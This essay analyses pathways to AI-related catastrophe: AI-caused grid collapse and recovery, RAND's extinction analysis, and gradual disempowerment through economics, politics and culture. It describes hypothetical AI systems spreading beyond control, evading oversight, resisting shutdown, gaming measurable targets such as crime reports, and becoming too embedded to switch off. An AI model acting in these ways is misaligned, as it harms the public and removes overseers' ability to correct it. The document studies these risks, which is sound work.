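The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that an AI-enabled attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. GovAI found no single technical obstacle to such an attack. The main difficulty would be organising it, because the attackers would have to hit dozens to hundreds of targets. An attack causing $10 billion in damage looks considerably easier.

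If hundreds of utilities used the same AI model, a fault in it could cut power across all of them without anyone coordinating the failures. But the fault would still have to keep the power off for a week, and one that only opened circuit breakers would leave the equipment ready to restart.

*Business Blackout* (2015), a study by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical cyberattack that damages 50 generators and cuts off power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. Half the power returns within three days, but some areas have none for weeks, and repairs take a year. Deaths rise as health and safety systems fail. Ports shut, and water supplies are disrupted because the pumps have no electricity. The estimated cost to the American economy is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. The study calls its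 scenario improbable but technically possible. *Integrated Infrastructure Cyber Resiliency in Society* (2020), by the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes a smaller British version that cuts off power to 9 to 13 million electricity customers.

These would be terrible disasters, but most of the world could still send help in each case. A year-long blackout for everyone on Earth would mean about 3 trillion person-days without power, more than 4,000 times as many as in GovAI's scenario. It would also do more damage per day, because food, fuel and medicines would run out. The cost estimates are therefore a poor guide to a worldwide collapse. However, even a blackout of this size would not be permanent.

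### What limits repair

Most power stations need electricity to start, since their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. After a total blackout, engineers begin with a few stations that can start alone, such as hydroelectric dams or plants with diesel generators. They use power from these to start a larger station, then move on to the next one. At every step, they have to connect roughly as much demand as the running stations can supply, because a large mismatch can shut everything down again. In 2025, Spain also received power from France and Morocco to help it restart, which would not have been possible if their grids had failed too.

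Physical damage takes much longer to repair. Large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local networks, can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build them to order. In 2024, the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council put the wait for a large one at 80 to 210 weeks. A utility that loses a few can often reroute power, but one that loses hundreds might have to ration electricity for years, although it could still supply water pumps and hospitals.

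The people repairing the grid depend on services that also need power. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* points out that telecommunications, finance, health care and transport rely heavily on electricity and would struggle without long-term backup supplies. Repair crews need diesel, working phones and clean water. The refineries that make the diesel need electricity and water, and water companies need chemical deliveries.

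Stockpiles let a region start repairs even if it can't replace the supplies it uses until power returns. Suppose it has enough diesel for ten days of repair work. If the repairs take eight days, power returns with two days' fuel left. If the damage is 50% worse, the repairs take 12 days, and the crews run out of fuel before they finish. The region can't make more without power, so a moderate increase in damage has turned a short blackout into a long one. Similarly, a few extra failures can bring down the coupled networks in Buldyrev and colleagues' model.

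The figures are invented. Real crews would try to avoid the trap by reconnecting a refinery first or trucking in fuel from outside, both of which are easier when the blackout is local. The collapse would be permanent only if something kept preventing such workarounds long after the first stocks ran out.

### How AI could make repair harder

An AI failure could begin in many countries at once if they all used the same model. Countries normally lend each other repair crews and equipment, and the factories that make spare parts can give priority to whoever needs them most. Suppose the world's factories build 2,000 large transformers a year. If one country loses 100, the factories can replace them in less than three weeks. If 50 countries lose 100 each, replacing them takes two and a half years, provided the factories have power.

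The physical damage is the least plausible part of this scenario. The CrowdStrike update of 2024 left the hardware intact. A software error would have to get past many different protective devices to destroy transformers in 50 countries, including some that software can't control. Countries also run their grids with different equipment and rules.

A system is also harder to repair while the cause of the failure is still active. Repair crews can wait for a storm to pass, but a faulty AI controller could disconnect each power station again as soon as engineers reconnected it. The engineers could prevent this by disconnecting the controller, if they had identified it as the cause and could run the station without it.

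A hostile or uncontrolled agent would be harder to remove, because it might return from computers that nobody had cleaned. The American research organisation RAND used this idea in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times with different participants. Participants had to advise the US president during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. RAND invented the scenario, so it shows how learning the cause late might complicate a response, but it is not evidence that agents can spread this way.

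Current AI systems probably couldn't make an infrastructure collapse permanent. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down. Axios also points to recent cases of agents acting maliciously on their own, so this conclusion may not stay true for long. But a long blackout would limit the agent that caused it, because data centres need electricity and their backup generators need fuel deliveries.

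The third difficulty is a shortage of people who can run the equipment by hand. After hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in December 2015, utility staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers themselves, and restored power within hours. Suppose a utility has 400 substations and 40 crews that can do this, each restarting five substations a day. The crews would finish in two days. If automation had left only four such crews, they would need 20 days, and by then the diesel in the earlier example would have run out.

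A utility whose staff had lost the skill to run the grid manually could train more people, but training takes time and needs someone who still knows the work. Losing that skill would also make the other two problems worse. A country with no crews of its own would want to borrow them from abroad, which wouldn't work if every country had automated the same jobs and lost power on the same day. If the cause of the collapse remained active, it would matter most where nobody could run the grid without the AI. Even then, manuals, retired staff and the equipment would survive, so the loss of manual skill is a stronger argument for months of disruption than for a permanent collapse.

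### Whether everyone could die

RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer of RAND explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by working out how AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. They did not consider whether AI would try to cause extinction.

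The team concluded that causing human extinction would be very hard but not impossible. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, though a huge, secret release of much stronger greenhouse gases could. The team also considered engineered pandemics a plausible threat, but the AI would need a way to kill communities that isolated themselves.

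In Vermeer's account, AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. It would need that independence because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. None of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

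The team did not include infrastructure failure among its three cases and set aside any collapse that left survivors, but its reasoning is still relevant to a blackout. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A blackout kills through thirst, cold, hunger and disease, mostly where people depend on the grid. It would do far less harm to people who already farm and draw water without electricity.

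*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, disputes how difficult extinction would be. It argues that once people had lost control, AI could take as long as necessary and could even order some people to kill others. This is a serious objection to the part of RAND's argument that relies on isolated survivors. However, it assumes that AI already rules the world, so it supports concern about an AI takeover rather than about infrastructure failure.

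### Whether survivors would rebuild

If extinction from a blackout is so unlikely, the value of e depends mainly on whether survivors could rebuild. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord is optimistic that they could. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans, and European civilisation recovered. Isolated peoples have also founded civilisations at least seven times without an earlier one to learn from. Survivors of a modern collapse would already have domesticated crops and animals, and could make tools from scrap metal instead of smelting ore.

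Luisa Rodriguez reached a similar conclusion about survival in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). She considered disasters that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's population, and thought it very unlikely that any of them would lead directly to extinction within a few decades. One reason is that stored food and other supplies would give survivors time to learn to produce their own. But people might survive for thousands of years as subsistence farmers without ever rebuilding an industrial society.

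The historical recoveries are also imperfect evidence. Most medieval Europeans already knew how to farm, while many people today have never grown food. Modern farms also depend on industry. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) modelled how a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure would affect maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. In the model, yields fell by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop, in the first year, while farmers still had stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. After the stocks ran out, yields were 35% to 48% lower than before the loss. Some regions in Europe, the Americas and Asia lost up to 95% of their yields, while most African countries had much smaller losses.

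A world that still grew half its crops could feed several billion people, especially if it stopped feeding grain to livestock. The greater danger would be failing to get food to cities without fuel, phones or payments. The resulting famine could be the worst in history, but rebuilding could begin in the regions that kept most of their harvest.

Industry might be harder to restart than farming. *Civilisation Resilience* discusses whether a society could industrialise again without easy access to fossil fuels, minerals and chemicals. People have already burned much of the coal near the surface. The science writer Lewis Dartnell argued in *Out of the ashes* (2015) that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult, though charcoal and water power could replace some of it. In response to this kind of worry, Ord argues that survivors could reach coal through existing mines more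 easily than people could in the eighteenth century. Infrastructure failure would also leave dams, railways, libraries and solar panels standing, whereas a nuclear war would destroy many of them.

Recovery could still fail if another disaster struck first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a small-scale example, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion had made one of the usual safety measures unavailable. A society weakened by a long blackout might likewise be unable to contain a pandemic, or might go to war over food. It might also recover in a less robust form and die out centuries later in a disaster that a stronger civilisation would have survived. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the chance of such a permanent loss an open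 and important question.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that a collapse is permanent, and agriculture took people hundreds of thousands of years to develop. Someone who calls an infrastructure collapse existential has to identify what would keep all the surviving groups from rebuilding, generation after generation. Lost equipment and skills are weak candidates, because people developed both once before with less to start from. A war or pandemic that followed the collapse is a stronger candidate, so infrastructure failure is more plausible as a contributor to an existential catastrophe than as its only cause.

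## How economies and states could come to need people less

Gradual disempowerment could happen while every power station keeps running, because it would come from institutions needing people less. Survivors of an infrastructure collapse, by contrast, would know what they had lost and could start to rebuild it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that this gradual loss could occur.

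They give two reasons why companies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, which is explicit alignment. The institutions also can't function without human work, which is implicit alignment. A mine owner who cares nothing for his miners still has to keep them fit enough to dig, and a state that wants engineers has to run schools. From this, Kulveit and colleagues build an argument in six claims:

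1. Economies, states and other large social systems now produce much of what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Explicit and implicit alignment keep them on course. The implicit kind is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.
3. If AI takes over human work and thought, both kinds of alignment weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
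4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, such as selling addictive products, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe.

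This could happen without any AI seeking power, so Kulveit and colleagues think that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their claims about the present are fairly safe, but it is much easier to dispute that people would lose influence if their work were needed less, since they might keep their votes, savings and legal rights after losing their jobs.

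### Two earlier scenarios

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He notes that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. An AI system can learn to reduce reported crime by trying many tactics and counting the reports, but it can't learn to prevent crime this way if nobody can count the unreported crimes. At first, better patrols serve both goals. Later, the system may find that discouraging complaints reduces reports more than patrolling does.

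People would notice some of these failures and correct the measure. But as society grew more complex, the corrections would become too hard for people to make unaided, so they would hand that job to AI as well, with another measurable target. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. He calls this "going out with a whimper". The same essay describes a more violent ending, in which influence-seeking AI systems stop cooperating once people depend on them.

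In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines a future in which companies buy software that does their managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other and with robotic factories, until this "production web" needs nothing from anyone outside it. It also sells people plenty of cheap goods, so courts looking for harm to consumers find none. By the time people agree that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they rely on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. The web gradually uses up the farmland and drinking water that humans need and machines don't.

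Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers do and once with banks automating instead of dropping out, and it ends the same way both times. He concludes that fixing one company or AI system would not help much, because competition would lead another to replace it.

A firm whose AI was loyal to its shareholders could also automate completely and trade at full speed, so it isn't obvious why competition would make it ruin the water they drink. Critch's firms do so because their real objectives are opaque products of training that no one chose. His scenario therefore requires misaligned AI, or owners who let a shared resource run down because each of them gains by using it. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains more fully than either predecessor why governments might not step in.

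### Wages and what an economy produces

Most households live mainly on wages. Companies make what people can pay for, so workers' spending leads them to provide food, houses and holidays without anyone planning it. If AI does the work instead, the money goes to its owners, who may prefer to spend it on chips and power stations for more AI. Production would then shift away from what most people need, even if nobody wished them harm.

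Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's output, as they roughly do in many rich countries, and automation cuts this share to 20%. Whether workers end up poorer depends on how much output grows in the meantime:

| Output | Labour's share | Total wages | Change in total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (before) | 60% | 60 | – |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | Down by a third |
| 300 | 20% | 60 | None |
| 600 | 20% | 120 | Doubled |

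In all three later cases, workers have lost two-thirds of their share of the country's spending power. This is relative disempowerment, which can happen even to people whose pay is rising. It becomes absolute when people can no longer get what they need. A one-third fall in wages would be painful, but most people in a rich country could still afford food.

The effect on wages depends on how fast output grows as labour's share of income falls. If that share falls from 60% to 20% over ten years while output grows by 2% a year, total wages drop by 59%. With growth of 25% a year, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) considers possible, total wages roughly triple. Even then, workers could be unable to afford particular things. Data centres use land and electricity, which could raise the prices of both, so a family with a higher wage and excellent free software may still be unable to pay its heating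 bill.

Wages could also keep falling as automation nears completion. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models this stage. In the model, total labour income depends on the number of tasks that still need a human, multiplied by how much AI improves people's work on those tasks and by how productive the surrounding economy is. As the number of human tasks shrinks towards zero, labour income holds up only if the other two factors grow fast enough to compensate.

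Comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to expect that some human work will always be worth paying for. For example, a robot might be able to write 100 reports or clean ten rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean five rooms. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten reports for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report. It therefore makes sense for the person to clean.

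Comparative advantage guarantees a person a job as long as robots are scarce, but not a living wage. If a hotel can rent a cleaning robot for $2 an hour, it won't pay someone who cleans half as fast more than $1. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes this point and cites Matthew Barnett's 2025 estimate that wages have about a 33% chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67% chance within a century. It attributes these odds to economic models, but any such model depends on an assumption about how soon machines can do nearly all work, which nobody knows.

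Human pay would hold up better in jobs where customers specifically want a person, as they may with a priest, a footballer or a nurse. If people spent a fifth of all income on such services, labour's share of income would stay at about 20% even if everything else were automated.

A different objection is that people don't need wages if they own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique from August 2025, points out that income that no longer goes to workers still has to go to someone, and that it goes to human shareholders unless AI systems can own property. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could add more of them so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

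This is a good answer to the claim that humans as a group must lose their wealth, but it is much weaker when applied to a household with $20,000 in savings, which earns $1,000 a year at a 5% return. Even if AI raised the return to 25%, the household would earn $5,000, far too little to replace a salary. Even according to the critique, wealth would become very concentrated. Christiano's essay also gives reason to doubt the value of ownership, because shareholders might come to rely on AI advisers that manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect.

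Most people would therefore depend on transfers. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that relying on redistribution only moves the problem. When he describes how people might lose economic power, others tell him that the state will redistribute. When he explains why the state might lose interest, they tell him that democracy and culture will prevent it. He finds each answer reasonable by itself, but each relies on an institution whose own need for people is also shrinking. His argument shows that redistribution isn't automatic, though a state could still choose it.

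### Why states listen to their people

A state normally gets its money, officials and army from its population, which gives people leverage even between elections. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If a general strike halves wages, the government loses 40% of its revenue. If only 10% of its revenue comes from wages and the rest from automated companies, the same strike takes away 5%. If AI also runs the hospitals and tax offices, they stay open during the strike.

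Soldiers also matter because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed within days. An automated army, if it obeyed its commanders, would remove this constraint on them.

Some states already rely little on their citizens' work for income. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, compares a future funded by AI taxes with "rentier states" such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil. It argues that such governments have little incentive to look after their people, and that most of those people live in abject poverty. This description doesn't fit Saudi Arabia or Oman, where governments have spent heavily on jobs and services for citizens while giving them little say in politics. These two countries are closer to relative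 disempowerment, where people's comfort depends on the ruler's goodwill.

Norway is harder for the theory to explain. It has earned enormous sums from oil yet remains fully democratic, probably in part because it was a democracy before it found oil and because it still taxes wages. Timing may therefore matter, and *Position* recommends passing its proposed tax before governments lose the incentive to do so.

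Pensioners are another apparent counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Explicit alignment can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But the example can't show whether it would still do so if the whole population were in that position, since today's pensions are funded by the work of people who expect to retire themselves.

People might also fight back long before they became powerless. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which he considers implausible. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of losing work to AI could similarly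 set off strikes, new parties or bans while most people still have jobs. Jedlička calls such a break in social life, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, a "social singularity".

The employees who asked Washington in July 2026 for a way to pace AI development are a small example of this resistance. The criticism is fair, and such resistance makes a smooth path to disempowerment less likely. But Jedlička's mechanisms include conflict and lock-in as well as reform, so they widen the range of outcomes more than they improve it. A government facing millions of unemployed protesters could share the wealth or restrict protest, and if it no longer needed their work, it would lose less by repressing them. Christiano expects that some states would slow automation and then fall behind economically and militarily.

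### If AI stays loyal to its owners

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems do exactly what their owners want, most citizens might lose influence, but the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would keep theirs. These few dozen leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether their rivalry was about to make them lose power, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. The paper estimates that all humans losing power despite loyal AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, but this figure is a rough personal guess with no derivation.

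Kulveit's answer concerns whom the AI would be loyal to. The most capable systems will probably come from large companies and governments rather than from individual citizens, and those institutions will already have relied on weaker AI for years. He has a point about ordinary citizens, but his argument does little to explain how the people in charge would lose control.

The critique itself describes one way this might happen. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that don't seek power but do pursue worthless aims of their own when they can get away with it. These systems are useful, so the people who deploy them get ahead. Customers come to think it fair for an AI to keep some resources for itself, and they choose products that don't bother them with warnings. Those who object deploy less AI and own a shrinking share of the economy. This could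 disempower everyone, but only if the AI stays moderately misaligned for years. The critique argues that it probably wouldn't, because people would also set millions of AI systems to work on fixing the problem.

The critique adds that handing decisions to a loyal and more competent AI could give people more control over what happens to them. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. By that definition, a government that took all its advice from AI would not be permanently disempowered if it could still dismiss the AI and manage without it.

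Managing without AI requires both a way to shut it off and people who can still do the work. In a 2025 post, the researcher who writes as GideonF explored how AI systems could permanently disempower people even if people can shut them down.

### Jobs, adoption and delegation so far

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect these changes to happen slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advancing AI, building useful products with it, and adopting those products, which depends on how fast organisations can change. Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many people to move into jobs supervising AI.

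American adoption figures are consistent with AI spreading slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI, measured by the same US Census Bureau survey question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, every firm would use it in about 13 years. But the survey counts a firm that drafts letters with a chatbot the same as one that has replaced its clerks, so the figure shows how widely AI has spread, not how much firms depend on it. Slow adoption would give people more time to respond but would not change the eventual outcome, and supervisors would keep their leverage only as long as the AI needed supervising.

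The best-known evidence on jobs comes from a series of Stanford University studies. The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. It did not find a similar gap across the labour market. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours. The data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

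The gap among young Americans could be an early sign of replacement, since junior staff often do the routine work that AI does best. Employers may also have cut hiring in occupations exposed to AI for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. The studies test only whether AI is reducing the need for human work. A young programmer without a job has lost income and bargaining power but can still vote. Nobody has yet measured whether governments listen less to people in the exposed occupations.

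Stable employment figures would offer only limited reassurance, because AI may not replace workers gradually. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models two ways the replacement could happen. If firms do best with a mixture of people and machines, they reduce the human share gradually as AI improves. If an industry has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement in AI can make the machine-only firms cheaper and drive out all the human-only firms at once, even though they would have looked healthy until then.

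Delegation to AI has moved much faster inside one AI company than in the wider economy. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The increase is evidence that skilled people will hand over a large part of a difficult job within months if the tools are good enough. Determining whether they are losing control of the work would require knowing how often they overrule Claude and how well they would do the work without it.

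Human supervision of AI may also weaken while people keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in everyday use of language models, where people may form judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values. It doesn't treat deferring to AI as harmful in itself, but it suggests that workers will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If such teams win because they are faster, and the people in them mostly pass on what the AI produces, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values even though employment figures still show people doing it.

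## Why lost human influence might not be regained

People who had lost influence to AI could try to take it back. Voters could elect a party that promised to remove AI from government, and companies could hire people again. Gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe only if such attempts kept failing. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues think these attempts might keep failing, because the economy, the state and culture could all become less responsive to people at once, and people could then use none of them to correct the others. A shortage of skilled people and dependence on AI for basic services could also make it harder to regain influence.

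### How money, politics and culture reinforce each other

Companies that profit from automation can use some of the money to protect their freedom to automate, by lobbying against limits on AI, funding election campaigns and buying media outlets. Kulveit and colleagues note that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI. Friendlier laws and public attitudes then allow more automation, which brings in more money. The tobacco industry used its wealth to influence lawmakers and public attitudes for decades.

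Whether such a loop runs away depends on its strength. Suppose AI companies gain one percentage point of the economy, and the influence they buy with it brings them another half point. That half point brings a quarter, and so on, until they have gained two points in total. If each point gained leads to g further points, and g is less than 1, then:

total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − g)

If g is 0.9, an initial gain of one point grows to ten, and if g is 1 or more, the gains continue until there is nothing left to take. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the links exist and that nothing makes them favour people, but they don't show that g is anywhere near 1. Governments did eventually tax and restrict tobacco. The paper also cites the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite its strong starting position. That example should worry people who expect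 to stay powerful by owning AI, but it also suggests that wealth won't reliably protect AI companies.

A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. Redistribution, for example, would give the state leverage over the people it supports. A household that receives $30,000 a year from the government would risk a lot by opposing it. If the state regulates AI-made media to protect the public, it gains power over what people see and say. Giving voters more direct control would avoid that, but it would expose the state to whatever AI-made media persuade voters to want. These trade-offs are real, though many healthy democracies pay state pensions and regulate broadcasting.

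### What people want and believe

People who could still vote might not use their votes to regain power if they no longer wanted it. To explain how this could happen, Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Beliefs and habits spread when people copy them. Some are useful, like recipes or money, and others exploit human weaknesses, but all have needed people to pass them on. This dependence on people limited the harm, because a community with ruinous beliefs tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the beliefs declined with it.

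AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, so a harmful ideology could outlast the communities it damaged. AI can also quickly test many versions of a message to find the one that holds attention best. People gradually learned to distrust spam email, but they would have less time to learn what to distrust in these messages.

An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Developers noticed and now usually train their products not to do this, so people were still able to correct this particular pattern.

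Human culture could also flourish while losing its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and reach more people than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The median conversation took 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared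 with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

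The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. By then, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

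These results fall far short of showing a culture that has stopped serving people. One conversation slightly changed one opinion among people who were paid to take part. The most important open question here is probably whether the effects of daily conversations would add up over years. The models also argued for whatever position the researchers gave them, so campaigners for human control could use them too. But those campaigners would depend on the developers, who can decide what their models will argue for.

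In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions used Claude models to classify 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users a false picture of reality, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always return to the chat to say so.

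The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with a moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may be because different kinds of users were leaving ratings. Users gave the potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when people had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false. People evidently object to harm they notice, and it is hard to notice that one of your own beliefs is false. A company that trains its models on such ratings could unintentionally reinforce the problem.

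All of this evidence comes from individuals' conversations with one company's product. The potential for harm was also concentrated in private life. It was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those on software. Someone who lets Claude script a break-up has lost something, but that doesn't change any institution. Evidence for the larger claim would have to show that such habits affect how people vote or govern, and that people can't give them up.

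### Losing the skills to take work back

To regain influence, people would also need the skills to do the work that AI had taken over. Kulveit and colleagues expect training to decline before AI can fully do a job, because students and employers won't invest in a skill that may soon be worthless. The resulting shortage of skilled workers would be another reason to automate.

Suppose a country has 900 senior grid engineers with 30-year careers, spread evenly across ages, and it stops training new ones. Thirty retire each year. After 25 years, 150 are still working, but even the youngest has only five years left. If training takes five years, this is the last moment to start. A year later the country still has 120 engineers, but none of them will work long enough to finish training a replacement. The country could bring people out of retirement or recruit abroad, though other countries may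 have stopped training engineers too.

There is little direct evidence that working with AI makes people worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that measured this, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

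The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since investigated the question in a prospective trial with doctors of different levels of experience.

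Even if the Polish drop is real, these doctors only became somewhat less effective at a task they could still do. Practice may also quickly reverse a decline that appeared within three months. The claim about society is much stronger, because it requires a whole profession to lose a skill and be unable to relearn it.

Many lost skills don't matter. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can't navigate by the stars but have GPS. The loss would be dangerous if people could no longer judge what an AI system is doing or manage without it.

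### When switching AI off would cause a disaster

People might want to switch an AI system off, and know how to do its work, and still not dare to do it. Essential services could reach this point without anyone planning it. In the following invented example, a grid operator becomes dependent on AI over 20 years, and each step saves money:

| Year | What the AI does | What happens if the operator switches it off |
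|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasts demand | Staff return to the old forecasting method and keep more power in reserve |
| 5 | Proposes each power station's output for staff to approve | Staff choose the outputs themselves, at a higher cost |
| 10 | Also adjusts 100,000 batteries and car chargers every minute | The grid can safely meet only 90% of peak demand |
| 20 | Runs a grid whose spare power stations have closed | The grid can safely meet only 60% of peak demand |

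Between years 5 and 10, the grid itself changes. A well-staffed control room could give 200 power stations a new setting every 15 minutes, which takes 800 decisions an hour, but adjusting 100,000 devices every minute takes 6 million. Retraining the old staff would no longer be enough, because the operator would also need a grid that people or simpler software could run.

Suppose that in year 20 the government discovers that the AI favours data centres over households whenever power is short. If the government switched the AI off, it would be deliberately causing an infrastructure failure, because it would have to disconnect up to 40% of demand at peak times, perhaps for years, until new power stations opened. Hospitals, water pumps and phone networks would compete for the remaining power. The government would probably leave the AI running and insist on changes, but it would have little leverage,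 because everyone would know how badly a shutdown would harm its own citizens.

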